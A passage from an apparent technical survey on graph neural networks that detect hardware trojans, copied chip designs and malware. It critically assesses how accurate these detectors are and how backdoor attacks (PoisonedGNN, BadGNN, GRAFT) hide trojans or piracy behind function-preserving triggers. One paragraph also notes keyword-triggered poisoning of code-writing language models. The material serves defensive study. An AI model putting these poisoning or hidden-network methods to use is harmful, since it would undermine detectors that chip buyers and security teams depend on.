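The training data came mostly from TrustHub, a public collection of benchmark trojans. Yasaei and colleagues started with 34 types of trojan in three circuits: AES, the PIC microcontroller, and RS232, which handles serial communication. They inserted some of the trojans into two other encryption circuits, DES and RC5, and added clean designs, which gave them 85 infected designs and 47 clean ones. In each test they held out every version of one circuit and trained the network on the rest.

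GNN4TJ detected trojans in design code with 97% recall and 92% precision, and in netlists with 84% recall and 91% precision. It took about 21 milliseconds to check a design as code and 14 seconds as a netlist.

Holding out a whole circuit tests a detector well on unfamiliar designs but less well on unfamiliar trojans, at least for DES and RC5. Their trojans came from the other circuits, so the training data already included them unless the researchers also removed the originals. GNN4TJ did better on the three encryption circuits than on PIC and RS232. Yasaei and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of similar circuits in training, so a buyer should expect worse results on a block unlike any of the training circuits.

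Precision would also be much lower in practice, because far fewer than half of purchased blocks are likely to contain trojans. When Yasaei and colleagues removed the scoring layer from the netlist version, it labelled every DES design infected and was right half the time, so half of those test designs were clean. If the other test sets had the same balance, the design-code detector flagged about 8% of clean designs. If 100 of 10,000 purchased blocks contained a trojan, the detector would flag 97 of them and about 830 clean blocks, so roughly nine out of ten alarms would be false.

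Alrahis, Patnaik and colleagues (2023), in *PoisonedGNN*, measured the original GNN4TJ's accuracy before trying to poison it. They used the smaller benchmark sets released with the software:

| Circuit held out | Graphs in the set | Test graphs | Accuracy | Effect of one design on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 29 | 5 | 80% | 20 points |
| PIC | 29 | 5 | 80% | 20 points |
| RS232 | 29 | 8 | 87.5% | 12.5 points |

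These accuracies correspond to one mistake per set. Overall, the detector classified 15 of 18 designs correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 96% for its accuracy. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the designs as independent and many are versions of the same circuit.

TROJAN-GUARD, Thorat and colleagues' 2025 detector, uses a broader mix of circuits, including processors based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Its dataset has 51 designs, 40 infected and 11 clean, although the stated training, validation and test sets add up to 52. Thorat and colleagues compared three kinds of GNN with two, three and five layers, averaging the results over five rounds of cross-validation. A two-layer graph convolutional network did best, with 92.4% accuracy and the 92.3% recall mentioned earlier.

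A detector that labelled every design infected would classify 40 of the 51 correctly, or 78%. The three-layer version of the same network did barely better, at 81.3%, and the five-layer version did worse, at 69.4%. The best model beats this trivial detector by about seven designs. That model may also have had an easier test than GNN4TJ, because Thorat and colleagues describe splitting the data by percentage, without keeping versions of the same circuit together. If one infected AES design is in the training set and another is in the test set, the network can score well partly by recognising AES.

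Thorat and colleagues also compared TROJAN-GUARD with GNN4TJ and another detector, without cross-validation. TROJAN-GUARD had the best recall on AES, at 93.3%, but the researchers describe results on PIC and RS232 as overfitted, meaning the models had fitted the particular examples too closely. Storing the best model's weights in 4 bits each instead of 32 saved memory but reduced its accuracy from 92.4% to 88.3%.

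### Finding the infected gates

When GNN4TJ labels an AES circuit infected, it doesn't show where the trojan is among thousands of operations. Several GNNs therefore classify individual nodes. *Node-wise Hardware Trojan Detection Based on Graph Learning* (2021) and *FAST-GO* (2024) do this for netlists, and *Golden Reference-Free Hardware Trojan Localization using Graph Convolutional Network* (2022) outputs the part of the circuit formed by the suspicious nodes.

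A gate's neighbours carry much of the information needed to classify it. Alrahis and colleagues describe an experiment on a related task, deciding which sub-circuit each gate belongs to. A conventional classifier that processed each gate's features separately was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 98.9% for a GNN with the same features. The features already included a summary of the neighbouring gates, so message passing helped beyond what that summary provided.

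*GNN4Gate* (2022) passes messages in both directions along the wires, so a gate's description reflects both the gates that feed it and the gates it feeds. On TrustHub circuits, it correctly identified 87.14% of trojan gates and 99.73% of normal gates on average. At those rates, it would flag about 26 trojan gates and 27 normal ones in a netlist with 30 trojan gates and 10,000 normal gates, few enough that an engineer could check them by hand. With 100,000 normal gates, there would be about 270 false alarms, but trojan gates are connected to one another, so a cluster of flagged gates would still stand out.

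*Fast and Accurate Identification of Hardware Trojan Locations in Gate-Level Netlist* (Chattopadhyay, Bisariya and Sutrakar, 2025) tried both approaches on 1,025 circuits, a much larger collection than the others. Its GNN classified whole designs with 62.8% accuracy and gates with 79.8% accuracy. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the value of gate-level accuracy depends on how many test gates belong to trojans.

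When Chattopadhyay and colleagues also considered each node's neighbours and their neighbours, accuracy rose to 97.7% for both approaches. But the estimated minimum saving in search time fell from over 90% with immediate neighbours to about 50% with the wider neighbourhood. This suggests that accuracy rose partly because the search covered more of the circuit, which made it more likely to include the trojan but less useful to the engineer.

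The low whole-design accuracy on this larger collection is a reason to doubt that results from a few dozen designs will apply to other designs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the networks and the trojans also differ.

### Recognising a copied design

A company that suspects theft has its own design as a trusted copy and wants to know whether another chip is based on it. The thief could be a factory, a customer with a limited licence, or a competitor that reverse-engineered the chip. Owners can hide a watermark in a design to prove ownership, but this usually requires extra circuitry, and thieves may be able to remove, mask or forge the watermark.

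Yasaei, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *GNN4IP*, compare the designs themselves. GNN4IP turns both into data flow graphs and runs the same GNN on each. The network has two graph convolution layers with 16 numbers per node. It keeps the top half of the nodes and takes the maximum of each number, which produces one vector per design. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $h_A$ and $h_B$:

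$$\hat{y} = \frac{h_A \cdot h_B}{|h_A|\,|h_B|}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and GNN4IP flags piracy if the score exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy, but a user can raise it to reduce false alarms.

Training uses pairs of designs labelled as similar or different. For a similar pair with similarity score $\hat{y}$, the loss is $1 - \hat{y}$, which is zero only when the two designs' vectors point in the same direction. For a pair labelled different, the loss is $\max(0,\ \hat{y} - 0.5)$, so a score of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.2 and any score below 0.5 gives none.

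In a sample of 50 comparisons of each kind, the average similarity score was −0.08 for different designs, 0.96 for different code for the same design, and 0.53 for processors compared with their own arithmetic units. Yasaei and colleagues interpret the 0.53 as the network detecting that one design contains the other. If training counted such pairs as different, a simpler explanation is that the loss stops penalising pairs of different designs once their score falls to 0.5.

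GNN4IP was 97.2% accurate on pairs of design codes and 94.6% accurate on pairs of netlists. Always answering "different" would have been right for 78% of all pairs. The researchers combined 390 design codes and 143 netlists into 85,725 pairs and reserved a fifth for testing. Each design code appears in 389 pairs, so if the split was random, practically every design in the test pairs was also in the training pairs. In that case, the accuracy is weak evidence of how well the network would do on designs it has never seen.

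GNN4IP missed fewer than one in a thousand pairs of similar design codes, so nearly all of its mistakes were false alarms. An owner who compared a design with 1,000 unrelated ones could expect about 30 or more false matches. An expert could check these, but a match alone would be weak evidence of theft.

Thieves may also rewrite a design to disguise it. Yasaei and colleagues compared six small benchmark circuits with obfuscated versions, whose structure had been altered to hinder reverse engineering. The average score was 0.998 for versions of the same circuit and −0.16 for different circuits. But the six groups contain 143 netlists, as many as the whole netlist collection, so the network had probably trained on them. Alrahis and colleagues caution that GNNs without information about a circuit's logical function can fail to match circuits that do the same thing with different structures.

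### Use in industry

GNN4TJ, GNN4IP and TROJAN-GUARD are research prototypes, and the papers that introduced them describe experiments on collected designs, not use by a chip maker. Defence organisations have taken an interest in this research. The US Office of Naval Research funded the 2022 work on GNN4TJ, and Sutrakar works at an Indian defence research laboratory. Companies that suspect theft can already hire firms such as TechInsights to take chips apart and examine them.

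Alrahis, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks*, describe another use of GNNs in chip design, arranging a chip's blocks in an industrial setting. Adopting a GNN is easier there because engineers check the finished layout anyway and can reject a bad one, whereas if a trojan detector wrongly clears a purchased block, later checks may not reveal the mistake. Alrahis and colleagues also expected designers to be reluctant to trust unexplained security verdicts, and in 2022 they found no work on explaining GNN verdicts in hardware security.

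## Can poisoning hide a hardware trojan?

A chip company may pay an outside firm to train its trojan detector. A dishonest firm can plant a backdoor that makes the detector label certain infected designs clean. Alrahis and colleagues tested this in PoisonedGNN, which they describe as the first backdoor attack on GNNs that process circuits. They attacked GNN4TJ, which labels a whole design infected or clean, and GNN4IP, which compares two designs to find copies.

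The trojan attack needs a dishonest trainer and a dishonest vendor. The company gives the trainer its training designs and a description of the network, such as the number of layers. The trainer adds the trigger to some of the infected designs and relabels them "clean". He also adds it to some clean designs, which keep their labels. He then trains the network and returns the weights. The vendor sells the company a circuit block that contains a trojan and the trigger. The detector labels the block clean, and the company builds it into a chip.

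The company doesn't fully trust the trainer, so it tests the detector and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target. The target might come from a contract, experience, or a simpler model that the company trained itself. So the trainer has to keep the detector's clean accuracy high.

Companies that train their own models can still be exposed to poisoning if they use somebody else's data. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) describes this risk for language models that write design code, which are not GNNs. Attackers can plant examples in public repositories such as GitHub. A model trained on these examples writes a trojan or a needlessly slow circuit when a request contains a rare keyword, such as "robust".

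### A chain of inversions as the trigger

PoisonedGNN's trigger extends the function-preserving pair of inverters described earlier into a longer chain. It inverts each bit with an XOR operation, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Combining a bit with 1 therefore flips it, and repeating the operation restores it:

$$(x \oplus 1) \oplus 1 = x$$

This also works on several bits. If an 8-bit adder outputs 00000101, one inversion gives 11111010 and another gives 00000101 again. Any even number of inversions returns the original value, but each inversion adds nodes and links to the graph. In one example, Alrahis and colleagues put 12 inversions between an adder and its output. They can enlarge the trigger by adding more inversions, or by writing the code one bit at a time instead of eight.

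The chain must also pass tests for idle or faulty circuitry, which simulate the design and record which lines of code ran and which bits changed between 0 and 1. Adding a constant and then subtracting it would also preserve the function, but only one bit in eight changed in Alrahis and colleagues' example. An inverted bit changes whenever the original does. Alrahis and colleagues therefore choose an output signal whose bits all change during simulation and insert the chain just before that output. Simply deleting the chain would disconnect the output from the rest of the circuit.

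### Results on trojans

Alrahis and colleagues used the three benchmark sets described earlier, which hold out AES, PIC and RS232 in turn for testing. They poisoned 15% (four designs), 20% or 25% of the training designs. Each trigger had 20% to 50% as many nodes as the circuit it was added to, so the smallest triggers had about 2,800 nodes for AES and 134 for RS232.

This table averages the results over the three circuits and three poisoning rates. The success rates for the two largest triggers follow from other averages in the paper.

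| Trigger size | Attack success rate | Poisoned detector's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 57% |
| 30% | 100% | 65% |
| 40% | 100% | 69% |
| 50% | 100% | 78% |

The original detectors' clean accuracy averaged 82.5%. Most of the attack's failures occurred with the smallest trigger and the lowest poisoning rate, a combination that succeeded about 60% of the time. At a poisoning rate of 25%, even the smallest trigger worked on every AES and PIC test design.

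Larger triggers improved both the success rate and the clean accuracy. Unlike the earlier toy detector, GNN4TJ has no separate weight for the trigger. Alrahis and colleagues suggest that a larger trigger is easier to distinguish from ordinary circuitry, so it would affect the detector's other classifications less.

GNN4TJ's pooling step, which discards 20% of the nodes, may also have contributed. A trigger with 20% as many nodes as the original circuit makes up about 17% of the enlarged graph, so pooling could discard all of it. A trigger with 30% as many nodes makes up about 23%, so some of it always remains.

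### Would the buyer accept the detector?

A buyer who expected 80% accuracy would probably reject a detector that scored 57%. With the largest trigger, the average gap is only about four points, or two extra mistakes across nine poisoned detectors. The trainer could probably get that detector accepted, but the vendor would have to add 50% more nodes to the infected design.

Five test designs are too few to judge a detector reliably. Suppose the buyer requires four correct answers out of five, the original detector's score on AES and PIC. A detector with a true accuracy of 57% would pass about 29% of the time, while an unpoisoned one with a true accuracy of 80% would fail about 26% of the time.

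The mix of test designs is a bigger problem. In one of Alrahis and colleagues' defence tests, the detectors labelled every design clean and were right on 20% of the AES and PIC designs and 12.5% of the RS232 designs. Each test set must therefore contain exactly one clean design. A detector that labelled every design infected would score 80% on AES and PIC and 87.5% on RS232, the same as the original detectors. The original detectors may have learned to recognise trojans and made one mistake per set, or they may have flagged every design. A buyer could check by measuring errors on clean and infected designs separately, but this would require more than one clean design.

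Each set had only one clean design, so a poisoned detector that scored below 80% must also have missed at least one trojan that carried no trigger. An attacker might not mind such misses, but they make the poisoning easier to notice.

The reported average attack success rates only add up if they count every test design, including the clean one, which needed no attack. Alrahis and colleagues' measures also don't include how often the original detector cleared designs with the trigger, so some of the success could be evasion rather than poisoning.

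### Hiding a second network in the detector

A dishonest trainer can avoid most of the loss in accuracy by tampering with the model itself. *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, by two of the PoisonedGNN researchers, describes one such attack, BadGNN. The attacker trains one GNN on clean data to detect trojans and hides a second in the model to recognise the inversion trigger. The combined detector flags a design only if the first GNN finds a trojan and the second finds no trigger.

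With 50% triggers, the attack success rate was 100%, and clean accuracy matched the original detector's on all three circuits. A buyer who tested only accuracy would have no reason to reject the altered detector. With 20% triggers, the success rate was 80% on AES and PIC and 87.5% on RS232, while clean accuracy fell to 60% on AES and 75% on RS232. The hidden network can only change "infected" to "clean", so accuracy must have fallen because it detected triggers in infected designs that had none.

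The ordinary detector learned from unaltered data, so strictly speaking this backdoor doesn't poison it. A buyer who outsources training therefore can't rely on checking the data. Inspecting the delivered model might help, because it contains a second network that the buyer didn't order.

### Hiding a copied design

In the piracy experiment, a dishonest firm trains GNN4IP for a design's owner. A thief, such as a factory or a customer, adds the trigger to the stolen design so that the detector won't match it with the original.

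Alrahis and colleagues used 74 netlists, all versions of three small benchmark circuits obfuscated in different ways. These form 2,701 pairs, of which 890 contain two versions of the same circuit and count as piracy. The original detector classified all the test pairs correctly. The attack used triggers of 2%, 5% and 20% of a circuit's nodes, at poisoning rates from 10% to 60%. With a 20% trigger and a 20% poisoning rate, the attack success rate and the poisoned detector's accuracy on clean data were both 100%.

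The lower success rates overstate how often the backdoor hid piracy. The averages were 75%, 84% and 93% for the three trigger sizes, but about 67% of all pairs were of different circuits, for which "no piracy" is already the correct answer. With the smallest trigger and the lowest poisoning rate, the success rate was 67.42%, so the backdoor may have hidden almost no piracy. If the detector still classified pairs of different circuits correctly, it missed on average roughly 25%, 51% and 78% of the pirated pairs. Alrahis and colleagues also measured success separately on pairs of the same circuit, and they note that this is the figure an attacker would care about.

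The attack still worked when 70% or 60% of the pairs were used for training instead of 80%. As in GNN4IP's original evaluation, though, the test pairs probably reused netlists from the training pairs, so this is weak evidence that the attack would work on unfamiliar circuits.

The inversion chain also may not help a thief if the owner has to recover the design from a finished chip, because the software that produced the chip will probably have removed the chain.

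### Defences against PoisonedGNN

Alrahis and colleagues first considered Neural Cleanse, which looks for a class that every input can be pushed into with unusually small changes. They expected it to fail because the trigger's size varies from circuit to circuit, but they didn't test it. They also argued that a buyer can't spot the trigger from a design's size without knowing how large the vendor's circuit should be, which the buyer doesn't.

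One defence tested was random subsampling, which splits a design into small samples and takes a majority vote, in the hope that most samples will miss the trigger. Each design yielded 20 samples, each containing ten random nodes and everything within two steps of them. The detectors then labelled every design clean, with or without the trigger, and even the original detectors became useless, because the samples had missed the trojans as well. Even if each of the ten neighbourhoods contained ten nodes, a sample would cover only 100 of the roughly 14,000 nodes in AES, and a majority of the samples would need to include enough of the trojan for the vote to detect it.

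*GraphProt* filters out anomalies, then chooses its samples using the graph's structure and features. It reports lower attack success with little loss of accuracy on standard graph benchmarks. Those results may not hold for hardware trojans, which are small and can look anomalous.

Alrahis and colleagues retrained three poisoned detectors on clean designs, with mixed results. The detectors had been poisoned with 50% triggers at a poisoning rate of 25%, and the attack success rate was 100% for all three. Retraining for 50 passes through the data did not change the success rate. Retraining for 200 passes, as many as in the original training, reduced it to 0% for AES and PIC but left it at 100% for RS232.

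If these rates also count the clean design, 0% means the retrained AES and PIC detectors flagged all five triggered designs, including the one without a trojan. That removes the backdoor, but flagging every design doesn't show that the detectors can distinguish trojans from clean circuits. In the RS232 detector, the backdoor may have survived, or the trigger may be large enough to mislead a clean detector. Testing the original detector on the triggered designs would have shown which explanation was right.

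Alrahis and colleagues object that a company with the resources to retrain fully wouldn't need to outsource training. For a detector this small, that is more a reason not to outsource. GNN4TJ took about 21 milliseconds to check a design, so 200 passes through 24 designs would take under two minutes at that speed. Training is slower than checking, but probably not slow enough to justify hiring an outside firm. Outsourcing might make sense for larger detectors.

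Finding clean data to repair a poisoned model could be harder than finding the computing power. *RTLGuard* (2026) makes this point about language models that write design code. Existing repair methods typically need a lot of clean data, and reliable chip designs are scarce. A company that gave the trainer clean designs and kept a copy would at least have those designs.

The simplest defence would be for a buyer to remove the trigger by simplifying every design before running the detector. The software that turns design code into a netlist already simplifies circuits routinely. Alrahis and colleagues ran designs with and without the trigger through a commercial tool of this kind and got identical netlists. For one memory circuit, they also compared the finished layouts, which differed only in minor wiring. They present the trigger's removal as an advantage for the attacker, because the chip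 contains the trojan but no trace of the trigger.

The open-source tool Yosys applies the same principle. One of its test files, Debian's *opt_expr_more.ys*, checks that it removes a double negation. The simplified circuit is a netlist, so the buyer would need a detector trained on netlists. Simplification may also delete some trojans, as Yasaei and colleagues found when preparing their training data. This is harmless if the company manufactures the simplified version, because those trojans never reach the chip.

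Alrahis and colleagues suggest that an attacker might respond by adding conditional statements to the trigger, which could make it harder to simplify. They leave this for future work.

### GRAFT's multiplexers

Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao (2026), in *GRAFT*, built their trigger from multiplexers, the hardware equivalent of an if-else statement. A multiplexer has two data inputs, and a control signal determines which one it passes on. If both data inputs carry the same signal $a$, the output is $a$ whatever the value of the control signal $s$:

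$$(s \land a) \lor (\lnot s \land a) = a$$

As with the inversions, the circuit's function stays the same while its graph changes. Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao argue that long chains of XOR operations with constants look artificial, whereas multiplexers are common in real designs. They did not measure how often an engineer or a tool would notice either trigger.

GRAFT uses graphlets, connected patterns of three to five nodes, to decide how to arrange the multiplexers. It counts how often each pattern occurs in the designs available to the attacker and gives priority to patterns that never occur. Among these it prefers patterns with few links, and it also favours patterns that are more common in the class the attacker wants. The network can easily associate an absent pattern with the attacker's label, but a defender who counted patterns the same way could also notice it, even though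 each multiplexer may look ordinary on its own.

The attacker chooses where to insert the trigger in two steps. He first ranks nodes by degree centrality, $d_i/(N-1)$, where $d_i$ is the number of links of node $i$ and $N$ is the number of nodes in the graph. He then removes each top-ranked node in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. He doesn't have the company's detector, so he uses a surrogate trained to imitate its outputs. This assumes he can get predictions from the detector, or an earlier version of it, before poisoning the training data.

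Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao tested GRAFT on GNN4TJ and GNN4IP, using datasets of the same sizes as in PoisonedGNN and averaging the results of five runs. Against GNN4TJ, the attack success rate was between 98% and 100% for every trigger size and poisoning rate, including 5%, or about one poisoned design out of 24. Alrahis and colleagues had treated four poisoned designs as the minimum. Against GNN4IP, the success rate was close to 100% when triggers made up 10% to 20% of a circuit's nodes.

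These figures do not show whether a buyer would accept the poisoned detector. Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao say that the user checks clean accuracy before accepting a detector, but their discussion of the results gives no clean accuracy for the poisoned ones. A detector that labelled every design clean would also have a 100% success rate, but any buyer who tested it on a known trojan would reject it. GRAFT's "backdoor accuracy", about 30% for trojans and 17–25% for piracy, is accuracy on inputs with the trigger, which the attacker wants to be low. PoisonedGNN uses the same term for the poisoned detector's accuracy on clean inputs, which the attacker wants to be high, so the two should not be compared.

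The accuracies on triggered inputs are also hard to reconcile with the success rates. If the test sets have the same mix as in PoisonedGNN, a detector that labeled every triggered design trojan-free would be right on 12.5% to 20% of them, somewhat below the 30% reported. The discrepancy is larger for piracy, where a detector that found no piracy in any triggered pair would be right about 67% of the time if the test pairs had the same mix as the whole dataset. GRAFT may have used a different mix, or calculated the two measures on different inputs.

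It is also unclear how much of the attack's success came from poisoning. GRAFT puts the trigger near nodes that strongly affect the surrogate's prediction, which could mislead even an unpoisoned detector. A comparison with the trigger only in the test graphs, like the one Zhang and colleagues made in 2020, would separate the effect of poisoning from the effect of the trigger itself.

Simplifying the circuit would probably remove this trigger too. YosysHQ's *Optimization passes*, part of the Yosys manual, describes a standard step that replaces duplicated multiplexer inputs with a single input. That should reduce a GRAFT multiplexer to a plain wire. YosysHQ recommends running this step and others in its group after each major stage of processing, although another step in the group deliberately leaves most multiplexers alone. Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao do not report testing whether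 the trigger survives simplification. They checked the altered circuits on 100,000 inputs and found no change in function, which confirms only that the trigger is harmless.

### Small test sets and gate-level detectors

The three trojan test sets contain 15 infected designs, but these are versions of only three circuits. If an attack hides all 15 and each design counts as independent evidence, its true success rate is probably above 82%, at 95% confidence. If each circuit counts as one piece of evidence instead, that lower bound falls to 37%. GRAFT's five runs show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky round of training, but they add no new circuits.

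These experiments are good evidence that function-preserving changes can serve as triggers and that a GNN can learn to respond to them. They give little indication of how often the attacks would succeed against a reliable trojan detector, because the original GNN4TJ may not have been reliable on these test sets.

Detectors that classify individual gates might be harder to fool. GNN4TJ classifies the whole design at once, so a trigger anywhere in the circuit can affect the result. A gate-level detector with two layers classifies each gate using only the nodes within two steps of it. PoisonedGNN puts its trigger just before an output, which may be far from the trojan. Alrahis and colleagues therefore expect gate-level detectors to resist the attack, but they did not test any.

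However, an attacker who inserted the trojan knows where it is and could place triggers beside it. The UGBA attack described earlier attaches triggers to the nodes the attacker wants misclassified, though in citation and social networks rather than circuits. In a circuit, the attacker would have to attach triggers to enough trojan gates that the rest didn't reveal the trojan, and the triggers would again have to survive simplification.

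*Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis* claims that a dishonest trainer can also use BadGNN on gate-level detectors, since the hidden network can check the whole design for a trigger and then override the classification of every gate. The paper tests BadGNN only on GNN4TJ. TrojanSAINT, a gate-level detector that trains on samples taken by random walks through the netlist, is an obvious next target. Gohil (2024) lists its claimed performance as 98% of trojan gates and 96% of normal gates identified correctly, which would give a backdoor experiment a stronger detector to start from.

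## How do graph networks recognise malware, and can their training labels be trusted?

Most of the hardware trojan detectors above learned from a few dozen designs, but malware researchers have far more material. AndroZoo, an archive at the University of Luxembourg, held over 21 million Android apps in 2022, according to *A Survey on Malware Detection with Graph Representation Learning* (Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues, 2023). That is too many to check by hand, so researchers usually take their labels from antivirus software. An attacker who can mislead that software can get false labels into the training data.

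### From a file to a graph

Users receive a Windows program as machine code, a long string of bytes. A disassembler, such as IDA Pro or Ghidra, translates the bytes back into instructions and works out where each function starts and ends. Inside a function, it begins a new block wherever the program can jump. In the password-checking program described earlier, the check ends in a jump, so the disassembler ends the block there and links it to each of the two blocks that can run next. It uses the call instructions to link functions in the function call graph.

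Android apps are easier to take apart because they contain bytecode, an intermediate form that keeps more of the original program's structure than machine code does. Tools such as Androguard can build both graphs from this bytecode.

Some links are missing from graphs made this way. A Windows program can use the system function GetProcAddress to look up a library function by name while it is running. The call graph then has a link to GetProcAddress but none to the function the program looked up. Running the program in an isolated environment and recording its calls would reveal the missing link. But this takes much more computing power, as Bilot and colleagues note, and it captures only the parts of the program that run.

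### From a graph to a verdict

Ling, Wu and colleagues, in *MalGraph*, describe a detector for Windows programs that uses both kinds of graph, one nested inside the other. It works in six steps:

1. A disassembler produces the function call graph. Some of the nodes are external functions, which belong to Windows or a standard library. The rest are local functions, which the program's author wrote.
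2. External functions have fixed and informative names, such as "fclose" for closing a file, so MalGraph gives each name its own code. Compilation usually removes the names of local functions, so MalGraph describes each of these by its control flow graph.
3. Each block in a control flow graph starts with a list of counts, including its calls, comparisons, arithmetic instructions and constants. Several rounds of message passing update these descriptions.
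4. For each number in the descriptions, MalGraph takes the maximum over all the blocks in the function. This gives one vector per function.
5. These vectors become the starting descriptions of the local functions in the call graph. More rounds of message passing and another maximum produce one vector for the whole program.
6. Small ordinary neural networks turn this vector into a probability that the program is malicious.

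The message passing is a simplified version of a GNN called GraphSAGE. In each round, the new description of block $i$ is

$$h_i^{(t)} = \sigma\left(W_1\, h_i^{(t-1)} + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} W_2\, h_j^{(t-1)}\right)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of the block's neighbours and $|N(i)|$ is their number. $W_1$ applies to the block itself and $W_2$ to the average of its neighbours, so training can give a block's own contents more or less weight than its surroundings. Kipf and Welling's network uses one set of weights for both.

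If a function has three blocks with the descriptions (0.2, 0.9), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4), its vector is (0.7, 0.9), the maximum in each position. Because the method takes maximums, as the trojan detector GNN4TJ does, adding unconnected harmless functions can't lower any number in the program's vector. An attacker could still affect the averages in step 5 by making the malicious functions call harmless ones.

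Ling and colleagues expected graphs to be harder to manipulate than the raw file. Adding random bytes to the end of a program can fool MalConv, a neural network that reads the file byte by byte, but does not change the program's functions or calls.

### How accurate are they?

The choice of GNN can matter as much as the choice between a GNN and a simpler model. *A Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Malhotra, Potika and Stamp, 2023) tested 14 models on MalNet-Tiny, a collection of 5,000 Android call graphs split evenly into one harmless class and four malicious ones. The GNNs received only the shape of each graph, with each function described by the number of functions linked to it and four statistics of that number among its neighbours.

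| Model | GNN? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Graph isomorphism network that combines all its layers | Yes | 97.7% |
| Graph convolutional network | Yes | 95.8% |
| FEATHER, statistics from random walks on the graph | No | 84.9% |
| Ordinary neural network with the same features as the GNNs | No | 80.5% |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 79.1% |

GraphSAGE did worse than a network that ignored the links, mainly because it misclassified harmless apps, which would cause false alarms in practice. A version that combined the descriptions from all its layers reached 92.9% accuracy. These accuracies were measured on validation data, which researchers normally use to choose a model's settings, so results on new apps would probably be somewhat lower.

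A network could also recognise most "downloader" apps, which fetch other malware, by size alone. Downloaders in this collection had between 40 and 117 functions, while every other class included graphs with nearly 5,000.

Many papers report even better results. Several of the Android detectors in Bilot and colleagues' survey have an F1 score above 99%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both are high. The scores come from different datasets, some private. One detector in the survey that combines both kinds of graph scored 90.9% on one private dataset and 72.4% on another.

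Old malware can make the task easier too. Drebin, a popular dataset, has 5,560 malicious apps collected between 2010 and 2012 and no harmless ones, so researchers have to add harmless apps from elsewhere. If those are newer, the network can get a good score by learning to tell old apps from new ones. *HiGraph* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average call graph had 183 functions for apps from 2012 and 1,131 for apps from 2020.

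HiGraph is a harder test. It contains 499,981 Android apps from 2012 to 2022, about 10% of them malicious, with a control flow graph for each local function. Chen and colleagues' detector, Hi-GNN, nests the two kinds of graph as MalGraph does. On apps from the same period as its training data, its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for malicious and harmless apps, was 0.761. A detector that labelled every app harmless would score about 0.47. F1 for harmless apps was probably at least 0.95, which would put F1 for malware between 0.52 and 0.57, far below the figures in the survey.

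Malware is hard to recognise partly because malicious and harmless apps have similar graphs. The clearest difference Chen and colleagues found was in cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function. It averaged 5.2 in malicious apps and 4.1 in harmless ones, a gap of about half a standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve, a random malicious app has a higher value than a random harmless one only about 63% of the time. Simple statistics of the call graph, such as the average number of callers, barely differed. This may be why Hi-GNN did better on all but one measure than GNNs that used only the call graph. Downloaders had the smallest graphs in MalNet-Tiny but the largest of any malware class in HiGraph, averaging about 1,450 functions. The graphs in the two collections are built differently, but a rule learned from one could still fail on the other.

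A comparison on Windows programs is less favourable to GNNs. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained and tested eight detectors on the same 241,070 files, half of them malicious, before trying to poison the detectors. MalGraph, which had beaten three leading detectors in Ling and colleagues' own tests, came seventh with an F1 of 96.4%. A detector that used summary statistics of the file scored 99.2%, and MalConv scored 98.7%. The malicious files came from malware collections and the harmless ones from Windows and commercial software, so the simpler detectors may have benefited from differences between the sources that are unrelated to malice. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a graph makes a malware detector more accurate.

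### Packing, obfuscation and change over time

A packed program stores its real code compressed or encrypted and restores it in memory when it runs. A disassembler reading the file finds only the short unpacking routine, so a packed game and a packed virus can have nearly identical graphs. Legitimate developers also pack their software, so packing alone doesn't prove that a program is malicious. Recording the program while it runs avoids the problem but has the drawback described above.

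Obfuscation makes code confusing but still readable to a disassembler, for instance by renaming functions or adding branches that never run. Some detectors handle it better than others. In Bilot and colleagues' survey, a detector that used a graph convolutional network on obfuscated Android malware had F1 scores from about 63% to 95%. Another graph model, which used only the number of calls each function makes, reached 97.2% on different data. Renaming functions doesn't affect these counts, though adding unnecessary calls does.

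Some files yield no graph to classify. Androguard produced no control flow graphs for about 7,500 (1.5%) of the apps in HiGraph. This happened about twice as often with harmless apps as with malicious ones, so an operator who blocked every app without a graph would mostly block harmless software.

Malware also changes over time, though perhaps more slowly in structure than in detail. Chen and colleagues give the example of CryptoLocker, ransomware that still found files, encrypted them and demanded payment after its developers replaced the encryption method. Chen's team trained Hi-GNN on apps from 2012 and tested it on later ones. Its F1 averaged 0.755 over tests running to 2013 and 0.715 over tests running to 2016. The decline is small, although the detector wasn't very accurate to begin with.

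### Where the labels come from

Labels usually come from VirusTotal, a website that checks each submitted file with more than 70 antivirus engines and stores the file with their verdicts. Anyone can submit a file, and paying or privileged users can download files that others have submitted.

A dataset builder then has to turn dozens of verdicts into one label. Chen and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least 15 engines flagged it and as harmless if none did. Yang and colleagues describe a lower threshold of about ten engines as common, and Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, cite research that found far fewer false detections above five. MalGraph's labels also came from VirusTotal reports.

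The label that researchers call "ground truth" is a vote among antivirus engines, which can all be wrong. The engines aren't fully independent either. Avast and AVG, which belong to the same company, gave almost identical results in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A GNN trained on these labels learns to predict the engines' combined verdict, and its accuracy on a test set labelled the same way measures how often it matches that verdict. Chen and colleagues' rule also excludes from the test set every app flagged by 1 to 14 engines, and these apps are probably the hardest to judge.

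The vote can also change, because antivirus companies update their engines. Verdicts on a new file keep shifting for about a year. Chen and colleagues ended their collection in December 2022 to give the verdicts time to settle, and they consider the labels for 2012 to 2020 the most stable.

### How scanners and learned detectors disagree

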